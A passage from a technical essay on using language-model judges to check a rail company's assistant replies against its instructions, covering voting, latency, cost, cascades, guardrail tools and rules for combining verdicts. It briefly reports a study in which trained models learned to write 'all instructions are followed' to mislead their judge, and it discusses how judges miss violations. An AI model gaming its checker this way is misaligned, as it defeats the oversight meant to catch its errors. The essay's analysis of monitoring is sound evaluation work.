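$$P_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

Taking the majority of three votes raises the accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time to about 90%, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 30% of the time to about 22%. In the coding test, three votes added between 0.4 and 3.3 points, and most of the gain came within five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. Over nine runs, it was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the requirements, so adding votes made errors on those requirements more likely.

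Voting over repeated runs is a poor substitute for checking each instruction separately. It averages out random variation, but the same list in the same order would produce much the same interference each time.

Votes from different models may help more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. That is less overlap than Rao and Callison-Burch found, though they selected one judge's most confident errors.

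### Smaller judges become more lenient

Joint checking can also affect what a company does with the verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two judges to train small models to answer medical and scientific questions. The small model wrote eight responses to each question. The judge's verdicts on a list of criteria determined each response's score, and training favoured the higher-scoring responses.

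The judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they checked instructions together rather than separately. The reference labels were majority verdicts from three larger models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as one of the judges. These results are therefore weaker evidence than results based on human labels would be.

The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, passed more criteria when it judged them together, especially those in the first and middle parts of the list. For the rail company, this would mean more missed violations. The results from the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

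A lenient judge is also less useful for choosing between responses. When Qwen2.5-3B checked the scientific answers one instruction at a time, all eight responses to a question received the same score in 3% to 5% of cases, depending on the model being trained, compared with 25% to 34% when it checked the instructions together. A group of equal scores provides no training signal.

The trained models still ended up fairly similar. Checking instructions separately produced the better average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between training runs. When a larger model was trained, each method scored better in two comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate verdicts don't always produce a better model. But training averages over thousands of verdicts, while a company that blocks a reply acts on only a few, so accuracy probably matters more to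 the company.

Other comparisons don't settle the matter. Su and colleagues reported a gain from checking each instruction, but they made several other changes at the same time. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, most judges gave more stable labels on longer lists.

### One impression can still affect separate verdicts

Giving each instruction its own call stops the judge from reading its earlier verdicts, but every call still contains the same reply. If the reply seems good overall, the judge may rate it more favorably on each instruction. Psychologists call this the halo effect in people.

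*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this in judges. The researchers collected pairs of responses to questions about images, and people decided which response was better on each of several criteria, such as completeness, factual accuracy and clarity. They then tested 25 models as judges, giving them one criterion per call and telling them to ignore everything else.

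For 206 of the open-ended questions, people preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on others. The researchers measured how often a judge's preferences also differed on at least one pair of criteria where people's did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 66.5%. UnifiedReward-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored 16.5%.

Even the best result is low. With three criteria, a judge that tossed a coin for each would reach 75%, because it would choose the same response all three times in only a quarter of cases. A judge whose errors were independent could not do worse. The open-ended questions had 3.3 criteria on average, so the judges' separate verdicts must have favored the same response more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

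A halo effect could explain why the judges' preferences agree across criteria, but so could a bias among some judges towards whichever response comes first. That bias wouldn't affect the rail company, whose judges read one reply at a time. The judges also did better on reasoning problems, where GPT-4o reached 84.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A judge's impression of a response can affect a single yes-or-no verdict. In a RuVerBench example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a system prompt tells a coding agent never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When the user asks for a key, the agent refuses and cites the rule. The judge has to decide only whether the agent kept its instructions confidential. It wrongly answers yes, reasoning that the agent refused to reveal the key.

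A judge could make the same mistake with a friendly refund reply that leaves out the bank details. The company can make this less likely by having the judge quote the words that name each document before giving a verdict. A program can then check whether every quotation appears in the reply.

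## Running the checks in parallel: time and cost

Checking each instruction separately multiplies the number of calls, but the customer doesn't have to wait for them one after another. If no check depends on another's result, the company's software can send them all as soon as the draft is ready.

### Which checks can run at the same time

Most of the rail company's checks can run together, because they need only the conversation and the draft.

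A check that applies only when another one fails has to wait for that result. Suppose the company has a second judge review every refund promise that the first judge flags. The second judge can't start until the first has finished, unless the company pays for both on every reply. The word limit involves hardly any wait, because a program counts the words almost instantly. A judge then needs to consider the exceptions only if the count is over 120.

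Some checks can start before the draft exists. Whether the customer is asking about refunds depends on the customer's messages, so a judge can decide this while the assistant is still writing. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, has a similar experimental option, described in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. It starts the checks on the user's message and the main model's response at the same time, and cancels or discards the response if the message fails a check.

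Checks that change the text are harder to run in parallel. If one check masks booking numbers while another reads the same message, the second check's result may depend on which finishes first. NVIDIA recommends running such checks in sequence.

### How long the customer waits

If the checks take $t_1,\dots,t_n$ seconds, the waiting times are

$$T_{\text{sequential}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i \qquad\qquad T_{\text{parallel}}=\max_i t_i+t_{\text{start}}+t_{\text{combine}}$$

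where the last two terms are the time to send the calls and to combine their verdicts. Suppose the rail company's four judge calls take 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, and starting and combining them takes 0.1 seconds. The customer waits 4.2 seconds if they run in sequence (ignoring that overhead) and 1.5 seconds if they run in parallel. A fifth check of one second would add a second to the sequential time and nothing to the parallel time.

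When stages depend on each other, their times still add up. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* estimates the time for its image checks by adding the times of the slowest check at each stage, which gives 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image. Adding rules barely changes that estimate, but adding a stage would increase it.

Running calls in parallel tends to save less time than the number of calls might suggest. Kolawole, Santhanam and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLELPROMPT*, split real user requests into independent parts and ran the parts at the same time on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The time fell from 10.27 to 3.49 seconds for questions about a text, but only from 3.23 to 2.38 seconds for keyword extraction. The study also reports larger speed-ups, of up to 5.72 times, but these are adjusted for differences in output length and don't reflect how long a customer waits. None of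 the requests was a compliance check, but the researchers also ran into providers' caps on how many requests a customer can send, which would affect compliance checks too. Under a cap of ten requests per second, sending 20 checks would take about two seconds.

#### The effect of slow calls

Parallel checks are only as fast as the slowest one, so occasional slow calls become a frequent problem. If each call has an independent probability $p$ of being slow, the probability that at least one of $n$ calls is slow is

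$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.05$, this is about 19% for the rail company's four judge calls and 64% for 20 calls. To get 5% with 20 calls, the company would need a judge that is slow only about once in 390 calls. Slow calls often cluster when a provider is overloaded, so the true share of delayed replies with 20 calls is probably lower than 64%. Even so, the average time of a single call is a poor guide to how long the customer will wait.

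One remedy is to send a second copy of any call that is taking too long and use whichever answer arrives first. If the two copies' delays are independent, both will be slow only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a delay with 20 checks falls from 64% to about 5%. This adds only about 5% more calls. It won't help much if the whole service is slow.

### When a check runs out of time

The company also needs a time limit that isn't too tight. If the limit is the time within which 95% of calls finish, 64% of replies with 20 checks will lack at least one verdict.

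Counting a missing verdict as a pass avoids delaying the reply, but a refund promise could then reach the customer because a server was busy. Counting it as a fail is safer but holds up good replies. In the main run by Rao and Callison-Burch, 9 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 5,003 separate calls failed. Their software recorded the three failures on yes-or-no criteria as "not met" and excluded the other six. At that failure rate, a company that ran 20 checks on each reply and counted every failed call as a violation would hold up about 3.5% of replies for technical reasons alone.

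The rail company could reasonably hold a reply until the refund check has succeeded, but send one even if the courtesy check timed out. In either case, the log should record "no verdict" for a check that didn't finish, because otherwise an outage will look like a sudden rise or fall in compliance.

### What the extra calls cost

Every separate call has to include the conversation and the draft again. If this shared text has $S$ tokens and the question about instruction $i$ has $q_i$, the judge reads

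$$nS+\sum_i q_i\ \text{ tokens in separate calls}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S+\sum_i q_i\ \text{ in a joint call.}$$

With 1,500 tokens of shared text and 100 for each question, four separate calls read 6,400 tokens and one joint call reads 1,900.

With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. The discount ends at the first difference, so the company should put the conversation and draft first and the instruction last. The cache holds only text that an earlier call has processed, so if all the calls start at once, the company may pay full price for each. Sending one call ahead of the others fills the cache but makes the customer wait longer.

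Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate and joint checking on 5,003 verdicts about 1,021 texts. Separate checking took one call per verdict and joint checking took one per text, so separate checking needed 4.9 times as many calls. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more accurate the joint verdicts were than the separate ones.

| Judge | Cost of separate calls | Cost of joint calls | Ratio | Joint minus separate accuracy | Same, without the learners' essays |
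|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Without caching, the ratio for Luna would have been 2.36, still far below 4.9. Gemini reported no cached tokens, yet its ratio was about the same as Luna's. The ratios are this low mainly because most of the money goes on the judge's output. The judge reasons about and explains every verdict in either mode, and joint checking reduced its total output by only about a third. DeepSeek's ratio is less informative because a reseller routed the two runs to different providers. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

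Caching could have saved more money with Luna. The prompts put the criterion before the text, so in all but three calls the cache covered little more than the general instructions at the start. Rereading the text therefore cost slightly more than full price, because OpenAI charges extra for writing new text to the cache.

The ratio generally rises with the number of instructions. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on the HealthBench sample, which has two criteria per text, and 2.47 on a set of dialogues with ten criteria each. The rail company's texts would include a conversation and perhaps the whole system prompt, so rereading them could make up a larger share of its bill than in this study. At the study's average cost per call, the four judge calls would still cost only about $1.50 per 1,000 replies with Luna and $16.50 with Gemini.

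#### What the money buys

The study's run times don't directly show which mode is faster. The separate run took 859 seconds for Luna and the joint run 802, but the separate run had twice as many calls in progress at once on most of the texts. The run times do imply that a separate call averaged at most about 2.7 seconds for Luna and 3.8 for Gemini. Joint calls had median times of 4.0 to 6.6 seconds for Luna and 4.9 to 15.7 for Gemini, depending on the set of texts. So separate calls are probably shorter, as each produces only one verdict, but the customer has to wait for the slowest of them. A slow call can take minutes; one in ten of DeepSeek's joint calls on the dialogues took more than 160 seconds.

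Joint checking was slightly more accurate overall than separate checking for all three judges. For Luna and Gemini, this advantage came entirely from the learners' essays, where joint checking scored about six points higher. Without the essays, none of the differences is distinguishable from zero. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, which most resemble the rail company's list, the differences ranged from 0.9 points in favour of separate checking to 2.2 points in favour of joint checking.

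Luna's individual verdicts differed between the two modes in 24.3% of cases. But repeating identical joint calls on a sample of the texts also changed 13.8% of its verdicts, so more than half of the apparent effect of the mode may be random variation.

The rated essays and dialogues were short, at most 1,114 words each. Peng and colleagues found large losses from joint checking only when the judge had to search a long record of an agent's work. The rail company might therefore use one joint call for ordinary questions and pay for separate calls when a conversation gets long.

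### Sending only the uncertain cases to a judge

A cheaper design, called a cascade, runs a fast classifier before the language model judge. Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, answers all the questions about a text in one request and gives a confidence for each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the confidence is $2\,|P(\text{yes})-0.5|$, which is 0 when $P(\text{yes})$ is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1. If the confidence is above a threshold, the cascade keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the judge.

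Jev judged all 1,021 texts for about six cents in 29 seconds. Luna's separate calls cost 29 times as much and Gemini's 325 times. But a cascade can be more accurate than its judge only if the classifier is right where the judge would have been wrong:

$$\text{cascade accuracy}-\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{a-b}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of verdicts. Among the verdicts that the classifier keeps, $a$ is the number that only the classifier gets right, and $b$ is the number that only the judge would have got right. On HealthBench, with Gemini as the judge, $a$ was 18, $b$ was 10 and $N$ was 406, a gain of 2.0 points that could easily be chance. This was the best gain on any of the nine sets when the researchers chose the threshold using the correct answers. When they chose the threshold on half the texts and tested it on the other half, the best gain was 1.5 points, and on six sets the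 cascade did worse than the best single judge. The gains are small because the judges tend to repeat Jev's confident errors.

The cost savings are more convincing. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the most accurate language model at less than half its cost. On HealthBench, it did so at 15.6% of the cost. Cascades work better with separate calls because a joint call has to process the full list even if only one verdict is uncertain. On a set of chemistry answers, switching the judge to joint calls raised the cascade's cost from 6.6% to 57.0% of the judge's own cost.

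### Running checks in order with NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes a simpler design. For each check, the developer writes a prompt that ends in a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response leaks internal data. The software runs the checks in the order listed, and at the first "yes" it blocks the response, skips the remaining checks, and sends a standard refusal.

Stopping early saves little when most replies are good. If the rail company ran eight checks this way and each independently failed 3% of replies, the software would still average 7.2 calls per reply. It would run all eight on 81% of replies, and those customers would wait for the full sequence. It therefore makes sense to put the cheap programs first, followed by the judges most likely to find a violation.

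Early stopping also hides violations. With the refund reply, the software would stop at the promise and never check for the missing bank details, so a rewriting model would be given only one of the two violations to fix. Parallel checks can have the same drawback. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, which runs such checks for a network gateway, cancels the remaining checks as soon as one blocks a request or has an error. A company that wants to repair replies should let every check finish.

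NeMo's documentation also warns that, in one version of its scripting language, the setting that selects the prompt carries over from one self-check to the next. If the developer forgets to set it for the second check, the software runs the first prompt twice and never runs the second.

The developer can run the checks in parallel instead by adding `parallel: True` to the configuration. NVIDIA recommends this for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. Checks that mainly use the local processor may gain nothing.

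### Holding, streaming or checking afterwards

A company that holds each reply until every check finishes can block any violation its checkers detect, but the customer must wait for both the full draft and the checks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* argues that this delay matters because users judge speed largely by how soon the first words appear.

The alternative is to show the reply as the model writes it and check it in pieces. NVIDIA's example configuration uses chunks of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens of context, and turns on `stream_first`, a setting that sends text to the user before its checks finish. The refund reply would fit in a single chunk, so the customer could read the whole promise before any check finished.

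Streaming also suits some instructions better than others. A checker can detect a competitor's name as soon as it appears, and a program can stop a reply at the 121st word. But a checker needs the complete reply to tell whether it lists all five documents or ends with a question. The end of a sentence can also make a promise conditional, as in "You will have your money back if we approve your claim." For replies as short as the rail company's, holding the reply is the better choice.

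The company can shorten the wait by having the judge write its verdict before its explanation. *Protect* (2025) describes a system that blocks or sends a message as soon as the verdict is ready and logs the explanation afterward. But an explanation written after the verdict can't help the judge reach it, and Lee and colleagues found that judges did better on the rarer labels when they reasoned first.

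Checking replies after they are sent adds no delay and allows for slower, more careful judges, but it can't stop a bad reply. It is useful for measuring compliance and deciding which instructions need a check before sending. NeMo's evaluation tools include a judge that compares recorded interactions with a list of policies, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.eval.check*. Its parallelism setting defaults to 1, and the documentation doesn't specify whether a higher value runs several policies or several interactions at once.

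### Timings from companies that use such checks

No company appears to have published timings from live traffic for a system that checks a prompt's instructions separately. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that, in the company's own tests, the first guardrail added about half a second and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further guardrails added little time and brought detection close to 99%. On its product page, NVIDIA similarly claims that five guardrails in parallel add about half a second. The tests used prepared conversations and covered general policies on safety, topics and attacks, so the results are probably a better guide to speed than to how well guardrails detect violations of a company's own instructions.

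The closest published example from a live service is Uber's, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). Uber separately checks every message to its AI agents and every response from them. Each check uses a single call to compare the text with everything on its lists of what the agent may and may not do, and the software holds the text until the verdict arrives. The researchers found that models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably answer within a tenth of a second, so Uber runs a small open-weight model on its own hardware.

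The model outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so nearly all its computation goes into processing the input. About 93% of that input is the same opening in every call, which the cache can supply. In load tests on one processor, with 5 to 50 calls per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% finished within 57 to 61, excluding network delays. If 20 of these checks ran in parallel, at least one would take longer than that 90% mark in about 88% of replies, but the customer wouldn't notice a wait of a tenth of a second. The extra calls would use up capacity, though, since 50 calls per second would cover only 2.5 replies per second at 20 checks each.

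For live traffic, Pal and colleagues report only that the system meets its time limit, wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. On their own benchmark, the best version wrongly blocked 3.6% and wrongly allowed 4.7%. The system also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of prompts, before the model reads them. If the rail company copied that rule, its longest conversations would go unchecked or unanswered.

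## Combining the verdicts into one decision

After the checks finish, the company's software must turn the list of verdicts into one action, usually sending the reply or holding it. The simplest rule is to hold the reply if any check fails.

### One failed check fails the reply

NVIDIA's *Compliance integrity evaluation* describes how NeMo Evaluator, a tool for testing models, combines verdicts. The developer groups the rules of a policy into sections, and a judge model checks all the sections in a single call. The prompt tells the judge to declare a response non-compliant if even one section fails. The tested model's compliance rate is the share of its responses that the judge declares compliant.

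The judge writes the overall verdict itself, so it could list a violation and still declare the response compliant. A company that copies this design can prevent this by having a program compute the overall verdict from the individual ones. In NVIDIA's sample output, the judge marks the only section "not applicable" and the response counts as compliant. That makes sense for a filter, since there is nothing to block, but it inflates the compliance rate if many test questions are unrelated to the policy.

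The *Instruction Following Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, is equally strict about what it checks. A response scores 1 if it follows every explicit instruction in the user's prompt and 0 otherwise. A response passes by default if the prompt has no explicit instructions, and a purely evasive response also passes. The refund reply would probably pass, because the customer only asked a question and both broken instructions are in the system prompt. A company would have to rewrite the judge's prompt before using this evaluator on its own rules.

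Some tools accept partial compliance. DataRobot's *Instruction Following* describes a test, limited to mechanical constraints, that passes any response meeting at least half of them. The refund reply would pass with 71%. But DataRobot handles an empty list more carefully than Strands does, recording the case as inconclusive.

### Scores and vetoes

A company could also give serious instructions more weight. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a training method, divides the instructions into hard rules and principles and gives each group its own weight:

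$$S=\frac{w_h m_h+w_p m_p}{w_h n_h+w_p n_p}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of hard rules, $m_h$ is the number that the response meets, and $w_h$ is their weight. The symbols with subscript $p$ are defined the same way for principles.

A weighted score suits training, where a response that breaks one instruction should score higher than one that breaks five. It is riskier for deciding whether to send a reply, because following the other instructions can offset a serious violation. Suppose a list of 20 instructions gives the ban on refund promises a weight of 5 and every other instruction a weight of 1. A reply that breaks only the ban scores 19 out of 24, or 79%, and would score higher on a longer list with the same weights.

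*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids this with a veto. Most criteria earn weighted partial credit, but a response loses all of that credit if a judge confirms any pitfall from a separate list. The rail company could similarly block any reply that promises a refund and use a score only for the other instructions.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) uses all-or-nothing scoring even in training, where a response gets a reward of 1 only if it meets every criterion. The paper found that models learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge, so it added two criteria to every list to detect this. A deployed assistant's draft could mislead a judge in the same way, so the company could add a similar check.

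### Writing exceptions and conditions as a formula

Neither a score nor a simple all-or-nothing rule can represent the rail company's word limit, which has one exception for timetables and gives way to the list of refund documents. These relationships need a logical formula. For instructions 2 and 4, it uses five facts that the checkers can establish:

- $T$: the customer requested a full timetable.
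- $N$: the reply has at most 120 words.
- $N_d$: the reply has at most 120 words, not counting those that list or explain the documents.
- $R$: the customer asks about refunds.
- $D$: the reply lists all five documents.

With $\lor$ for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", a reply follows both instructions if

$$\bigl(T\lor N\lor(R\land N_d)\bigr)\;\land\;(\lnot R\lor D)$$

The part before the central $\land$ states the word limit and its exceptions. The part after it requires the documents only when the customer asks about refunds. The table compares this formula with a rule that requires at most 120 words and all five documents in every reply.

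| Reply | Simple rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The refund reply, with four of the five documents | Hold | Hold |
| A 140-word refund reply that spends 40 words on all five documents | Hold | Send |
| A 300-word timetable that the customer requested | Hold | Send |
| A 90-word answer about luggage | Hold | Send |

The formula can also save time. A reply of at most 120 words that lists all five documents satisfies the formula whatever the customer asked, so the software doesn't need to wait for a judge to decide $T$ or $R$.

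Sequences of steps need similar care. *LsrIF* (2026), another training method, ignores the branch of a condition that doesn't apply. For each failed step, it multiplies the credit for every later step by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5 and the rail assistant skips the booking look-up, a correctly worded departure time earns half credit. When deciding whether to send a reply, it is simpler to treat the skipped look-up as a separate violation.

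#### How NSVIF's solver evaluates the formula

In NSVIF, the checking system described earlier, a model writes such a formula as a short program for a solver called Z3. Each verdict becomes a variable that is either true or false. Z3 returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some set of values makes every statement in the program true, and "unsat" if none does. For the refund reply, the program could be:

```python
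from z3 import *

T, N, Nd, R, D = Bools("T N Nd R D")
s = Solver()
s.add(Or(T, N, And(R, Nd)))       # word limit
s.add(Or(Not(R), D))              # refund documents
s.add(T == False, N == True, Nd == True, R == True, D == False)
print(s.check())                  # unsat
```

The last `s.add` line contains the verdicts. Since $R$ is true and $D$ is false, the statement about documents can't hold, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the reply fails. Once every verdict is known, Z3 has nothing left to search for, so an ordinary line of Python would give the same answer. A solver is more useful when some verdicts are missing or when the company wants to know whether its instructions can all be satisfied at once.

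The prompt that Su and colleagues published for this step mistakenly has the model declare every variable true before adding the actual verdicts. If a verdict is false, the program then contains a contradiction, with the same variable both true and false, so Z3 returns "unsat" whatever the formula is. If the model followed the prompt literally, every reply to a customer who hadn't requested a timetable would fail, because $T$ would be false. The NSVIF benchmark couldn't reveal this flaw because its tasks join all their instructions with "and", so one false verdict should fail the response anyway. The rail company can fix the prompt by leaving out the initial declarations.

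### How errors accumulate over a list

Under an all-or-nothing rule, small error rates in the individual checks can cause many compliant replies to fail. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a reply that follows all 20 of its instructions passes every check only 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). At a 5% false-alarm rate, it passes 36% of the time.

To see what the filter achieves overall, suppose the assistant follows each of 20 instructions 97% of the time, and the checkers catch 80% of violations and raise false alarms on 2% of the instructions that the reply followed. If everything is independent:

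1. The assistant follows a given instruction and the checker passes it with probability $0.97\times0.98=0.9506$.
2. The assistant breaks it and the checker misses the violation with probability $0.03\times0.20=0.0060$.
3. The instruction therefore passes its check with probability $0.9506+0.0060=0.9566$.
4. All 20 instructions pass with probability $0.9566^{20}$, or about 41%.
5. The reply follows all 20 instructions and also passes every check with probability $0.9506^{20}$, or about 36%.
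6. Among the replies that pass, the share that are fully compliant is $0.363/0.412$, or about 88%.

Before checking, only 54% of replies were fully compliant. In general, if the assistant follows each of $n$ instructions with probability $q$, the false-alarm rate is $f$ and the share of missed violations is $m$, the compliance of the replies that pass is

$$\left(\frac{q(1-f)}{q(1-f)+(1-q)m}\right)^{n}$$

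Out of 1,000 replies, the software sends 363 good ones and 49 bad ones. It holds the other 588, of which 407 are bad and 181, nearly a third, are good. With the rail company's eight instructions and the same rates, the software would send 70% of replies, and 95% of those would be fully compliant, compared with 78% of all replies before checking.

Halving each error rate in turn shows which matters most:

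| Change | Replies sent | Fully compliant among those sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 88% |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 1% | 50% | 88% |
| Missed violations fall from 20% to 10% | 39% | 94% |
| Instructions broken fall from 3% to 1.5% | 53% | 94% |

Reducing false alarms lets more replies through but barely changes their quality, because false alarms remove good and bad replies at almost the same rate. Reducing missed violations improves the quality of the replies that get through but barely changes how many do. Both improve only when the assistant follows its instructions more often, so a company whose assistant keeps failing the same check should try rewriting the prompt before buying a better judge.

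### When the errors are not independent

As Xu and colleagues found, violations tend to cluster in hard requests, so the calculation is too pessimistic. Reliability engineers face the same problem with a machine that works only if every part works. If two parts share an uncertain success rate $\theta$, the probability that both work is

$$E[\theta^2]=E[\theta]^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

which is higher than the independent answer, $E[\theta]^2$, whenever the rate varies. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) concludes that assuming independence gives a conservative estimate for such machines.

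*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how strongly violations of different instructions correlate. Vasileva gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 instructions and checked the responses with programs. The average correlation between two instructions' failures was only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Most of this correlation came from shared features of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every instruction that depends on that number.

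Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but weak correlations add up over a long list. Suppose four-fifths of the requests are easy, and the assistant follows each instruction 99% of the time on those and 89% on the rest. It still follows 97% of instructions overall, and the correlation between any two failures is about 0.055, slightly less than Vasileva's average. Yet 67% of its replies follow all 20 instructions, compared with 54% if failures were independent. With the same checkers as before, the software sends 48% of replies, and 94% of those are fully compliant.

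Those averages hide poor results on hard requests. For these requests, the software sends only 11% of the replies, and about four in ten of the replies it sends break an instruction. A company should therefore look separately at the figures for its hardest requests.

Following one instruction can also make a model more likely to break another. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, found signs of a trade-off between giving a complete answer and staying within a strict length limit. Such a trade-off would make a model less likely to follow every instruction on a list that includes both kinds. Such pairs seem to be uncommon, at least among mechanical rules, since only one of the 601 pairs that Vasileva measured had a negative correlation.

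Errors that judges share across instructions make the filter worse at catching bad replies. A reply that breaks three instructions normally gives the checkers three chances to catch it. If a friendly tone makes every judge lenient at once, those chances shrink to one. In the extreme case where the judges either catch all of a reply's violations or miss them all, the compliance of the replies sent falls from 88% to 85% in the original example, and from 94% to 91% in the example with hard requests. The drop is small because most non-compliant replies break only one instruction. (In the original example, 74% do.)

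Fewer compliant replies are held when false alarms cluster than when they are independent, because a reply with five false alarms is held only once. If all the false alarms fell on the same 2% of compliant replies, 98% of compliant replies would pass, compared with 67% if the false alarms were independent. The true figure is probably between the two, and the company can measure it by running the checks on replies that people have already approved.

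### Ways to hold fewer good replies

The company can treat instructions differently according to how serious a violation would be. If the judge for refund promises gives a probability, the company can lower the probability at which it holds a reply. Suppose this raises the share of promises caught from 80% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 6%. In 1,000 replies with 30 promises, missed promises fall from 6 to about 1.5, while good replies held by this check rise from 19 to 58. That may be worth it for a promise that costs the company money. But if all 20 checks were this strict, only 29% of compliant replies would pass.

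When a reply fails the check for a minor instruction, the checker can log a warning and still let the reply through. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels its 642 instructions by type, including "require", "forbid", "prefer" and "allow". Failing a "prefer" instruction could reasonably lead to only a warning, and an "allow" instruction needs no check of its own because no reply can break it.

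Another option is to run a second check only after a failure, and to hold the reply only if both checks fail it. In the original example, this adds an average of 0.87 checks per reply. The table shows the effect of each rule, assuming independence and that five of the 20 instructions are serious. The stronger second judge confirms 95% of the violations that the first judge caught and clears 90% of its false alarms.

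| Rule | Replies sent | Fully compliant among those sent | Follow all five serious instructions, among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 54% | 86% |
| Any failed check holds the reply | 41% | 88% | 97% |
| Only the five serious checks can hold it | 80% | 61% | 97% |
| Any failure, after a second judge of the same quality agrees | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| Any failure, after a stronger second judge agrees | 61% | 86% | 96% |

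Holding a reply only for serious failures nearly doubles the number sent, with no loss of protection against those failures. However, 39% of the replies sent break at least one instruction, nearly always a minor one. A second judge of the same quality keeps many good replies from being held but also clears some real violations, so the company should use its best judge for second checks. Both effects will be smaller if the second judge mostly repeats the first one's errors.

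The second judge can also be a person. Someone who reviewed every reply that failed the refund check at its original settings would read about 43 of every 1,000 replies, of which 24 would actually promise a refund. That workload is manageable, but the customer has to wait for the reviewer. Reviewing every held reply in the original example would mean reading 588 of every 1,000.

People who read only the failures never see the violations that the checkers missed, so the company should also have them read a random sample of replies that passed. In the original example, about 12 out of 100 such replies would contain a violation. For testing guardrails, NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times on the same data and having people label some cases for each policy, especially those where the judge is inconsistent. Those cases are useful for finding unclear instructions, but estimating the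 judge's overall error rate from them would make it look too high.

### When no reply can satisfy every instruction

An all-or-nothing rule also works only if some reply can pass every check. If one of the rail company's instructions required every reply to end with a question and another required it to end with a legal notice, accurate checkers would hold back every draft. Su and colleagues acknowledge that impossible instructions could make NSVIF retry forever.

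Longer lists of instructions are more likely to contain a contradiction. Vasileva built her prompts by combining instructions at random from a pool of 36, and she discarded combinations that no response could satisfy. She discarded about 32% of the combinations of four and 98% of the combinations of twelve. Both figures are consistent with about 6% of pairs contradicting each other, since four instructions make 6 pairs and twelve make 66. A company's instructions should contradict each other less often than random ones, because someone wrote them to work together.

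Ranking the instructions by priority lets the software resolve conflicts between them. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) first drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one, then requires the response to satisfy all the others. If the system prompt requires JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for plain text, the method drops the user's lower-priority request and a JSON response passes. In the rail company's case, the legal notice would probably outrank the closing question, so the check for the question would return "not applicable".

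When two instructions are hard but possible to satisfy together, a ranking can also help the software choose between imperfect drafts. Suppose one draft omits the bank details, while another lists all five documents but runs over the word limit and lacks a closing question. The first draft has fewer violations, but if the list of documents ranks highest, the software picks the second, which lets the customer make her claim. Su and colleagues plan to replace their pass-or-fail formula with a search for the best available response, and say that the difficulty is deciding automatically what "best" means. A company can define "best" for its own prompt by ranking the instructions itself.

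The company should decide before deployment which conflicts the ranking covers. If the software excused every failure to follow a lower-ranked instruction, the assistant could omit the closing question even in the many replies that have room for one.

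## Rewriting a response that fails a check

Blocking a bad reply protects the company but leaves the customer without an answer, so the software can have a model rewrite the reply instead. The model receives the conversation, the system prompt, the failed draft and a list of the instructions the draft broke. The software then checks the new version and repeats the process until a version passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

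### Repairing the refund reply

Suppose the first rewrite of the refund reply removes the promise and supplies the missing bank details, but adds a long account of how the company reviews claims. Even without the list of documents it has 150 words, so it breaks the word limit, which the original reply followed. The software asks for a shorter version and gets this:

> I'm sorry your train did not run. We can review a refund claim once we have your ticket, booking confirmation, photo ID and bank details. Shall I send you the link to the claim form?

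This version is short enough and contains no promises, but it leaves out the proof of payment, which both earlier versions included. If the software rechecked only the word limit, the one instruction the previous version broke, it would send this reply and the customer would submit an incomplete claim. The software therefore has to run every check again after each rewrite. The next version restores the proof of payment and passes.

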